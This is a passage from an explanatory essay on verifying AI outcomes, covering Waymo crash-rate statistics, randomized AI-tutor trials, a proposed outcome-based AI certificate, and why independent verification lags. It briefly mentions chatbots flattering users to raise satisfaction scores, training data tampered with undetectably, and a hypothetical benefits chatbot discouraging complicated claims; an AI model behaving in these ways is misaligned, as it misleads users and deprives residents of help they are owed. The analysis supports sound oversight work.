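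*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, and has been submitted to a journal. The three researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

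Only 22% of the crashes were in the "yes" or "maybe" group. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

That judgement about what people report greatly changes the comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample before the researchers removed the trivial ones. Dividing all 372 by the same mileage gives about 7.4 per million miles, which would make Waymo's crash rate look 80% higher than that of human drivers. The filter is justified because people rarely report a scratched bumper to the police, so the figures for human drivers leave out most crashes that minor. But a reader who saw only the raw count, or only the final percentage, couldn't tell how much the filter changed the result.

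The IIHS results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure was based on two crashes. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, where its own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

In San Francisco, the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Most of the rest is probably geography, because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its figure towards the districts it serves. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city, so the finding of fewer crashes is secure, although the exact percentage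 is much less certain.

### What independent analysts dispute

Few critics dispute the arithmetic. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that nobody knows yet, and much of the argument is about which drivers to compare the cars with. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens if Waymo replaces typical driving, but it is a low bar for a professional driver, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a driverless car "safe".

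The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers instead. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. It does look fragile, because Waymo doesn't run a public service in New York, so the two fleets drive on different streets. And if Waymo had only about three such crashes, reclassifying one or two more would change its rate drastically. But it is fair to ask how Waymo compares with for-hire drivers, since a city that licenses robotaxis may mostly be replacing taxis. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi crashes and mileage that would allow a proper comparison.

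Insurance claims come closer to settling which human drivers to compare against. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars.

Empty cars can make robotaxis look safer, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 28% of their more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell as much as crashes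 with injuries. Empty seats therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang had an AI model classify these descriptions without the coded data filed with them. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Of 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, the model classified 20 as not worth reporting to the police because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using the coded airbag data. They still had to read text that companies had partly redacted, and they warn that reading every description won't be practical as fleets grow.

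### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare for Waymo to report separately. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of it driving N miles without a death is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So after N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate is about 3/N per mile.

The research institute RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show a rate no worse than that, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death. If there were a single death, that distance would no longer be enough, even if the cars were much safer than people.

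The current figure is similar. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts US road deaths last year at 36,640. Dividing by the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022 gives about 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles, which implies a requirement of about 260 million miles. Mileage has grown a little since 2022, so the requirement would be closer to 275 million.

Waymo's 271 million miles are right at the threshold by this calculation, but the calculation uses deaths on all roads, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets. The IIHS data allow a closer match. Human drivers in the four areas studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, the threshold falls to about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

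Waymo has driven twice that far. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but most of Waymo's miles came later. If its cars have been in one fatal crash, whoever caused it, the bound rises to 4.74/N and the requirement rises to about 215 million miles. With two fatal crashes, the requirement is about 286 million miles, more than Waymo had driven by June. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

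Showing that the cars are clearly better takes longer. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how fatalities would turn out. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would produce 11 deaths over that distance. If driverless cars produced five, the upper bound would be about 10.5, just below 11. A billion miles is therefore roughly enough to confirm that a fleet has halved the death rate, but not a smaller improvement. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) puts the required distance even higher.

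By then the software will have changed many times. Waymo pools results from different versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. More than 80% of its miles date from 2025 and 2026, so the total mostly reflects fairly recent cars, but it can't show whether the latest update made them worse.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers can randomly assign access to an AI tutor, which they can't do with car crashes. The students without the tutor provide a baseline for what would have happened anyway. Results from three randomized trials of AI tutors came out in 2026.

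Google DeepMind ran the first in Sierra Leone and reported it in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. For eight weeks, teachers led lessons with a tutor based on Google's Gemini model. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which Google DeepMind equates to more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

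In August, Oreopoulos and Low published *One Click Away*, which reports on a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor available. They seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

In October, Liu and colleagues reported a harmful effect in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. Their trial involved 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

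These results don't contradict one another. The trials had different tutors, students and measures of success, so they don't show which difference mattered most. A final grade may also reflect things that a maths test doesn't. Google DeepMind had a stake in its own result, though a flattering result is harder to arrange in a randomised trial than on a benchmark.

Each trial measured the effect of giving a tutor to a particular group of students under particular conditions. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations among students who use it, but only one in ten does. The average gain across the class is then 0.03, which would be hard to detect in most trials. If a teacher gets everyone to use the tutor, the average gain could be ten times as large. The same tutor could also do harm in a course where students use it to do the work they were meant to learn from.

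A claim such as "this model improves learning" is therefore incomplete without the conditions of the test, just as a good driving record in Phoenix isn't evidence about driving in snow. A school choosing a tutor would learn most from a trial with similar students, similar lessons and a similar role for teachers. If there isn't one, it could give the tutor to a randomly chosen half of its classes for a term. This would require far less testing than 275 million miles of driving, because test scores are available for every student and fatal crashes are rare.

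### What general-purpose AI is missing

For both driverless cars and AI tutors, people can count the outcomes, check a record of who or what was exposed to the AI, and compare the results with a baseline. Driverless car companies must also report crashes. Without that requirement, the public would mostly hear about crashes that reached the news.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, shows how incidents can go unrecorded without that duty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 1.67 driverless-car incidents in the database per million autonomous miles in California. Over the 23.4 million miles driven in four years, that implies about 39 incidents. Teoh and colleagues counted 736 crashes over a slightly shorter period, after removing duplicates and other unsuitable records. Many were too minor for journalists to notice, so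 a database that relies on news reports would miss them.

The paper also shows why incident counts need to be considered alongside miles driven. The number of incidents rose very slightly from month to month while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the data don't show that the cars improved. Even the rate is rough, since the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. The paper compares it with a human rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, but that figure counts crashes, not crashed vehicles, so the two aren't directly comparable.

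Outsiders have even less information about chatbots. Suppose a database lists 100 cases of dangerous medical advice one year and 200 the next. The rate fell by a third if people asked three times as many medical questions in the second year, but it doubled if they asked the same number. The company could estimate the number of medical questions from its logs, but the public can't. Knowing the total number of conversations wouldn't be enough, because most have nothing to do with medicine.

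Outcomes are harder to count as well. A dented car is obvious, but someone who follows bad advice may get better anyway, or get worse and never blame the chatbot. The baseline is also uncertain, because whether the chatbot helped depends on whether that person would otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

Outsiders won't get a rate from the EU's unpublished incident reports either. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring deployed AI systems. Better monitoring could give companies the data they need, but NIST isn't a regulator and can't make them publish it.

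The gaps are much smaller when a general-purpose model does one defined job. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds knows how many requests it received and how many payments it later had to reverse, and it can compare both figures with those for its human staff. It could publish the reversal rate next month if it wanted to, or if a customer or regulator insisted.

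## The proposal to certify outcomes

If the shop published its reversal rate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't confirm the figure or help other buyers judge it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate that would, by having independent assessors check what an AI system does for people once it is in use. A vendor could reach the higher grades only by showing that the system does some good.

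### Responsible and trustworthy AI

The proposal depends on a distinction between "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", terms that people often use interchangeably. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use "responsible AI" for what a company does internally to build and run its systems well. They call a system trustworthy only if outsiders can verify that its real-world results are safe, reliable, fair and beneficial.

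The hardest requirement to meet is that the technology be "beneficial". Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that people who accept a technology's documented risks should benefit in return. Head-scan software that only flagged bleeds doctors would have caught anyway might be safe, but it would struggle to earn a high grade.

Certifying outcomes suits benefits and harms that happen often enough to measure. It is much less useful for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because the outcome data would come only after the harm had occurred. Assessments of that risk will have to rely mostly on tests and process evidence, even if outcome data improve.

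The certificate would have to meet five requirements:

- It produces standardised results, so that buyers can rank systems against one another.
- It covers the deployed system, including its users and the organisation around it, for as long as people use it.
- It measures benefit as well as risk.
- The assessors are third parties with no conflict of interest, and someone oversees them in the public interest.
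- Buyers, investors and regulators can act on the result without reading a technical report.

The first two are hard to satisfy together, because the more closely an assessor looks at one deployment, the harder it is to compare the result with those from other deployments. For example, a ranking of the AI tutors tested in Sierra Leone and Tennessee might mostly reflect differences between the schools.

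### Scores for ten existing schemes

To show that nothing like this exists yet, Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten instruments as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. Three of those dimensions matter most for the proposal.

| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
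| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | None | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
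| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

None of the ten instruments is strong on impact, and six give no market signal. The first finding is believable because ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and EU assessors don't ask whether a product helps anyone, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues state that none of the ten requires evidence that it does.

The individual scores are much less reliable. The text refers to eight dimensions, but the table has seven. The authors chose the instruments and assigned the scores themselves, and their full reasoning is in a companion document. They recorded their confidence in each score, but the table doesn't show it.

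Some of the scores are also odd. The EU AI Act is rated "strong" on assurance, although most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signal, although Anthropic publicly announced its certificate. It also gets "none" for impact, although it requires companies to assess how their AI could affect people, while companies' own toolkits get "partial". There may be good reasons for these scores, but readers can't work them out from the table. The table also leaves out SOC 2, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues use as a model of a signal that buyers act on. Only the Digital Trust Label is rated "strong" for market signal, and SOC 2 might have been too.

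The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has an interest in finding a gap. Its founder, Catherine Feldman, co-wrote the paper and, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile, leads a collaboration to develop "evidence-based certifications for trustworthy AI". Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that they don't endorse a specific scheme. They want certifiers to be open about their competing interests but include no such statement themselves. This is a reason to check the two schemes closest to the proposal against their own documents, though it doesn't make the gap imaginary.

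### The Digital Trust Label

Despite its similar name, the label has a different origin: the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, started work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022 as a consumer mark for digital services in general. The foundation's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) added rules for AI and raised the number of criteria from 35 to 43. The criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. For instance, a labelled service must encrypt data in transit, report personal data breaches within 72 hours, tell users where its AI may be unreliable, and let them ask for a person to review an algorithm's output.

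These criteria are sensible, and some go further than a management-system standard because they concern the service itself. But the accuracy criterion only requires the company to have ways of assessing accuracy, and sets no minimum. None of the 43 criteria addresses whether users end up better off.

An auditor from SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company, checks the service, and a panel of experts reviews the findings. According to SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*, a service must meet every criterion to earn the label, which lasts three years. The same page still gives the number of criteria as 35.

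The auditor and the owner of the label used to be separate. According to ThePrint, the auditor sent its report to the foundation, where a committee did a second check. In January 2025 the foundation handed the label to SGS, its long-standing auditor, as SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) announced. SGS now runs the scheme and sells the audits. It may do both honestly, but the old arrangement gave outsiders better protection against a lenient audit.

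Uptake has been slower than the foundation hoped. In May 2022, five services had the label, and Swiss Digital Initiative (2022) expected fourteen more organisations to get it that year. These included UNICEF's Swiss branch, UBS, Coop, Julius Baer and OneLog, all of which ThePrint later listed as committed to getting it in 2023. SGS names Cisco, Swiss Post and the insurer wefox among the adopters, so at least some of the pledges were kept, but its announcement gives no total.

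Each label covers one service, such as Swiss Post's online service "My consignments", certified since 2023. Papakonstantinou and colleagues credit the label with "documented procurement value" but cite no document where they make the claim. SGS advertises higher consumer confidence and brand loyalty without giving figures.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that trust labels for AI have raised users' trust in some studies but not reliably, and that they may matter most for systems people find moderately trustworthy. Even a large rise in trust would be ambiguous evidence that labels help people, because a label that raises trust in good and bad services equally makes people worse at choosing.

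### IEEE CertifAIEd

The engineers' association IEEE certifies AI products against ethical criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The company and the assessors first agree on the product's scope and ethical risks, which determine the criteria that apply. According to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, the company then writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how the product meets those criteria. An authorised certifier reviews this document independently and decides whether to issue the certificate.

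In November 2021, IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn its mark. According to IEEE, the pilot covered only one AI system, which sorts incoming customer-service emails at a local energy provider. The Case for Ethics ran to about 150 pages. Slides from Digital Austria (2022) list examples of the evidence, including role definitions, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts. Most of these are process evidence, but the list also has data analysis results, which could include error rates. An outcome study would have measured whether customers got the right answer sooner.

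The testing firm TÜV SÜD issued another certificate to the company Digicust. It based its procedure on the CertifAIEd assessment and finished in summer 2024 after about a year, according to Digicust's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible artificial intelligence applications*.

IEEE lists about 300 authorised assessors, but customers are harder to find. It keeps a public registry of certified products, but its overview of the programme quotes only one customer, the City of Vienna. IEEE promises that certification will help "grow product adoption", again without giving figures. A shortage of trained people doesn't seem to be holding the scheme back, although a course in AI ethics wouldn't prepare anyone to run a trial.

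A company can also get a cheaper mark. After a licensed assessor carries out a basic review, the company can pay $499 a year to list its product as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these reviews don't meet the requirements for certification, but buyers who see the logo may not know that assessment and certification are different.

### Models from green building and medicine

Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow the idea of grades from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building earns points for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and site, and the total determines whether it is rated certified, silver, gold or platinum. It doesn't need a perfect score in any category, and a tenant can understand a gold rating without knowing anything about insulation. NTIA's *Market Development* also points to LEED as a possible model for AI.

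LEED's record on energy should worry anyone copying it. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) compared the measured energy use of 100 certified buildings with that of conventional ones. On average, the certified buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, but 28% to 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and energy use had little correlation with the level of certification. The study is old, and LEED has since revised its rules. Still, an average saving across the scheme is little help to someone choosing between a silver and a gold building, who needs the grade to indicate how each building performs.

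The proposal's other model is medicine, which ranks evidence by how well it separates a treatment's effect from other causes. Expert opinion is at the bottom. Observational studies come next, and they can mislead because patients who get a treatment may have already been healthier or richer. Randomised trials, like those of the AI tutors, avoid this problem, and systematic reviews at the top pool the results of many studies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the grade to rise with the quality of the evidence, so that a vendor always has a reason to collect better data, but they don't want to demand a clinical trial for every AI product.

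A ranking of evidence measures how certain a result is, not whether the result is good. The university trial that found an AI tutor lowered grades, for example, was strong evidence of harm. A top rating would therefore have to require a good result as well as a good study. But if the scheme combines both into a single LEED-style score, "gold" could mean a large benefit with weak evidence or a tiny benefit that is almost certain. Buyers would be better off seeing the size of the benefit and the strength of the evidence separately.

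### A certificate for a benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that tells residents which welfare benefits they can claim and how to apply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't set thresholds for their grades, but they describe the tiers in enough detail to sketch what would happen.

For the entry tier, the vendor would give an assessor its safety tests, incident records, monitoring logs and governance documents. The assessor might also ask the chatbot 500 questions with known answers and check that somebody fixes the mistakes. This could take a few months. It would be useful for the city to learn that the chatbot usually gets the rules right and that complaints reach a person, but the city wouldn't learn whether anyone received money they would otherwise have missed. So the lowest grade in a scheme for certifying outcomes could be awarded with almost no evidence about outcomes,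 and many residents would see only that the chatbot was certified.

The top tier would need a measure of benefit, and the choice of measure would favor some interests over others. The city's finance department might want fewer phone calls, while residents presumably want the money they are owed, quickly. A chatbot that discouraged people with complicated cases from applying would reduce calls but leave some residents without that money. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would certify nothing unless the affected communities had defined benefit. A panel of claimants and welfare advisers could choose the main measure before the study began, perhaps the share of eligible people who receive a benefit within six months. The people who most need help would be the hardest to recruit. If the panel in another city chose a different measure, nobody could rank the two cities' chatbots.

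The study itself could be a randomised trial in which half the eligible visitors get the chatbot and half get the existing website. Suppose 40% of people using the website receive a benefit within six months, and the chatbot raises this to 44%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,400 people,

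where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages. If 400 eligible people joined each month, enrolling all 4,800 would take a year. The last of them would need six months of follow-up, and the analysis and audit might take another three, so the result would arrive after 21 months.

An average gain could also hide a group that lost out, such as people who don't speak the local language well. If they were a tenth of visitors, detecting the same four-point effect among them would take a trial of about 48,000 participants. A small town with 20 eligible visitors a month would need 20 years to complete even the basic trial. It would have to rely on results from elsewhere, which might not apply if its residents or benefit offices were too different.

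The vendor would probably have changed the underlying model several times before even the large city had its answer. Waymo has the same problem, but it keeps counting crashes after each update. The city could similarly keep giving a small random share of visitors the old website, and repeat the 500 questions whenever the vendor changed the model. That would keep the certificate roughly up to date, though some residents would go on getting what might be the worse service.

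The top tier is still possible, since a big city could easily run a trial with 4,800 people. But such a trial is a research project, and few vendors would start one just to get a badge.

### The objections and the replies

Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider three objections to their proposal, one of which is that organisations can't yet measure what the certificate requires. They reply that frontier developers already produce much of the relevant evidence, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records, so the task is to standardise it and have someone independent verify it. This answers the objection for the entry tier but not for the top one, because most of the evidence they list is about models and internal processes, and their central argument is that such evidence isn't enough. A frontier developer also doesn't have the city's benefits records. They add that the thresholds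 will rise as the measures of benefit mature, which may be true but postpones the difficult work of measuring benefit.

The legal objection is that regulators have a better claim than voluntary certifiers to decide what AI systems must achieve. "Verifying AI Trustworthiness" replies that regulation and certification do different jobs. Law sets the minimum, standards turn it into specifications, and certifiers check whether a system meets them. This is mostly right, since a voluntary certificate doesn't stop a legislature from acting.

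The claim that certificates can give buyers a signal now, while legislation catches up, is less convincing. IEEE began collecting input for CertifAIEd in 2018, and there is still little sign that buyers routinely ask for it. The proposal's example of progress in the United States is Connecticut's pilot, which won't start until October 2027, so it is evidence that lawmakers are interested in certification but not that certification works.

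The last objection is that buyers may not care about certification, and existing schemes give little reason to think they do. An international group of experts convened by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute found "limited demand signal in the marketplace" for AI certification (*AI Certification Working Group Report 2024*). Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. They conclude that the certificate has to be built into procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation, which concedes that buyers won't create enough demand on their own.

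They are encouraged by SOC 2, which spread because large customers demanded it. But those customers were protecting themselves, since a supplier that leaks their data costs them money. When a benefits chatbot gives bad advice, the resident who never gets the payment bears the loss, and if the city funds the benefit, it may even save money. The city therefore has much less reason to demand a certificate than a bank has to demand a SOC 2 report. A national government could make the certificate a condition of funding the chatbot, which would probably work. But the scheme would then depend on public rules to create demand, so it would have to wait for the slow legislation it was meant to precede.

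## Why verification lags behind mitigation

Weak demand from buyers is only one explanation for the shortage of outside evidence about AI. Researchers also blame the disadvantages of being candid, what assessors choose to test, how auditors are paid, and a lack of methods and people. Here are short answers to the same six questions about each of the eight attempts to supply evidence.

| Attempt | Who checks | What they check | Criterion | Access | Who sees the result | If it is bad |
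|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | Models | Mostly its own | Full | Public, in part | The company decides |
| Outside evaluators | Groups the company invites | Models, some internal practices | Varies | Negotiated | Company; public gets less | Rarely a documented fix |
| New York City hiring audits | Auditor the employer hires | Selection or scoring rates | No pass mark | Applicant data | Public, if posted | Nothing under that law |
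| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Auditor the developer hires | Compliance with its safety framework | Mostly its own promises | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Public, redacted | Possible state lawsuit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifier the company hires | Management system | Published standard, own risk limits | Records and staff | Public sees the certificate | No certificate |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Usually the vendor | Product and quality system | Law, with most standards unfinished | Full | Regulators, on request | Possible fine |
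| Driverless-car crash record | Waymo and independent researchers | Crashes per mile | Human drivers' rate | Crash reports and mileage | Anyone | Possible recall |
| Outcome certificate (proposed) | Independent assessor | Effects on people | Not yet set | Not yet set | Buyers and regulators | Low grade or none |

So far, only the driverless-car record combines assessors the company didn't choose, a benchmark from outside the company, and data anyone can download. A good explanation of the lag must also account for this exception.

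### Buyers can't pay for what they can't see

Papakonstantinou and colleagues begin with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. When sellers know which goods are bad and buyers don't, bad goods can drive out good ones.

Suppose a market has equal numbers of two AI products that buyers can't tell apart. The sound one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, because its maker pays for testing and safeguards. The imitation is worth 40 and costs much less to make. Buyers will pay the average value, 70, for either. The maker of the sound product then loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only imitations remain, the price falls to 40.

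A certificate that only the sound product can earn would fix this. If it adds 10 to the cost of each unit, the sound maker spends 90, charges 100 and makes a profit of 10. But if imitators also apply and a share p of them pass, the average certified product is worth (100 + 40p)/(1 + p), and buyers will pay no more than that. At a pass rate of 10%, the price is about 94.5 and the sound maker still makes a profit. At 20%, the price is exactly 90 and the sound maker only breaks even. Above 20%, it would sell at a loss, so it leaves the market again even though it can be certified.

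An imitator can sell its product for 100 with certification and 40 without, so passing is worth 60. Applying costs 10, so it is profitable on average once the chance of passing exceeds one in six. A certifier therefore doesn't have to be very lenient to attract the companies it should be keeping out.

If the allegations against Delve are true, some SOC 2 auditors passed nearly everyone. Buyers kept asking for SOC 2 reports, perhaps because they didn't know, or because they only wanted a document to keep on file. In the second case, they differ from the buyers in Akerlof's model, who care about the quality of what they buy.

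Investors have trouble telling companies apart too. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Reframe Venture, which trains venture capitalists in responsible AI, worked with two partners to survey 56 venture capitalists. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by the survey's research lead, adds that only 27% felt they had enough in-house expertise and only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general.

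Fourteen per cent of 56 is only about eight people. The organisations behind the survey promote responsible AI to investors, and people who agree to answer such a survey probably like the idea already, so the 73% may well be too high. The same bias makes the 14% more believable, since investors with no interest in the subject are unlikely to be better at it.

The survey also contains some evidence against the lemons argument. ImpactAlpha reports that stricter purchasing rules at large companies are making responsible AI a sales requirement. SOC 2 spread similarly. These cases suggest that buyers can demand evidence when they expect to bear the loss, although they may accept poor evidence.

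The argument is much weaker for harm to strangers. If both products in the example were worth 70 to their buyers, and the imitation were dangerous only to other people, a perfect certificate would leave the price at 70 and the sound maker would still lose 10 per sale. Biological weapons pose roughly this problem. A software firm that uses Claude to write code gets no better code if Anthropic proves that the model can't help a terrorist. Better information for buyers won't produce that proof, so someone else has to require it or pay for it.

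Customers may also reward the wrong behavior even when they can see it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that chatbots that tell users what they want to hear get higher satisfaction scores but become less reliable. They compare this with social media, where companies earned more by holding people's attention, whether or not users benefited.

### Candour gives rivals and plaintiffs something to use

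Voluntary disclosure has not solved the lemons problem for AI, although a decades-old argument in economics says it should. If a careful company published its test results, buyers would suspect any company that kept quiet. The next-best company would then publish to avoid suspicion, and so on until only the worst had anything to gain from silence.

One reason verification lags is that buyers can't check what a company publishes. Another, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, is that documenting a system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk that a company wrote down but didn't fix can hurt the company more than one it never acknowledged, and a rival that says little avoids this problem.

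Suppose the vendor whose software missed bleeds in elderly patients hasn't fully fixed the fault, and that publishing its finding would win $2 million in sales from hospitals that value honesty. If publication also raises its chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit from 1% to 6%, that adds $2.5 million to its expected legal costs, so the vendor does better by keeping quiet. A rival that never tested on elderly patients can truthfully say that it knows of no such problem in its own software.

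Several cases fit this explanation. Employers in New York City and developers in Illinois have reason to fear that plaintiffs will use their audits, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to avoid helping other AI developers.

Waymo is harder to explain because it publishes mileage that nobody requires, which lets critics recalculate its crash rate. But federal rules had already made its crashes public, and a list of crashes without mileage makes a large fleet look unsafe. Waymo had little to lose by adding the mileage, and its crash rate compares well with that of human drivers. This suggests that requiring companies to report bad news can lead them to publish more evidence voluntarily, at least when their results are good. Zoox faces the same requirement and still doesn't publish its mileage, so the requirement doesn't always have this effect.

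The penalty for candour also leaves part of the lag unexplained. It gives companies a reason not to publish their weaknesses, but an auditor can examine those weaknesses in confidence and publish only a conclusion. A company that refuses a confidential audit must have some other reason, such as cost, fear of leaks or fear of the conclusion.

### Assessors test what companies can hand over

According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, most assessment also wrongly focuses on how a model performs in tests before release, when people's experience depends on the whole system around it, including who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. Because such assessment concentrates on harms, a company that meets the legal minimum has little reason to show that its product does any good, and ends up doing only what the law requires.

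The New York audits, the ISO certificates and most system cards fit this description. The driverless-car record is an exception, and AIUC-1 is a partial one because it tests the agent that customers will use.

But this describes the lag more than it explains it. Assessors have practical reasons to test models rather than study them in use. A developer can run a test once and show the result to 10,000 customers, whereas a study of the model in use may have to be repeated for each customer. The developer also owns the model and can give it to an assessor right away, but hospitals own the patient records and employers own the hiring records, and the developer may not be able to get either. Waymo avoids this problem because it operates its own cars and keeps its own records of where they go.

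Some researchers want assessors to look more closely at how AI systems are developed. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspecting the finished product can't establish that it is safe, so someone has to oversee the whole design process. For example, an attacker could tamper with a model's training data in a way that nobody can detect in the finished model. An auditor who only tested the model, or only counted complaints about it, would learn of the attack too late.

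They and Papakonstantinou and colleagues mostly worry about different dangers. Outcome evidence suits frequent harms, such as missed bleeds, and process evidence suits rare disasters. Current schemes neglect ordinary patients, but demanding only outcome evidence would neglect those disasters.

The neglect of benefits matters when one person buys the system and another is supposed to gain from it, as with a school's AI tutor or a city's chatbot for public benefits. It matters less when the buyer is also the one who is supposed to gain. A shop, for example, will stop paying for a refund agent that doesn't save money, whether or not the agent is certified.

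### The company picks and pays its auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to be lenient. Critics of AI audits often raise this problem, but the best evidence about it comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to get a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified by the regulator every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor. Even so, plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

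Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old rules reported paying on average. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

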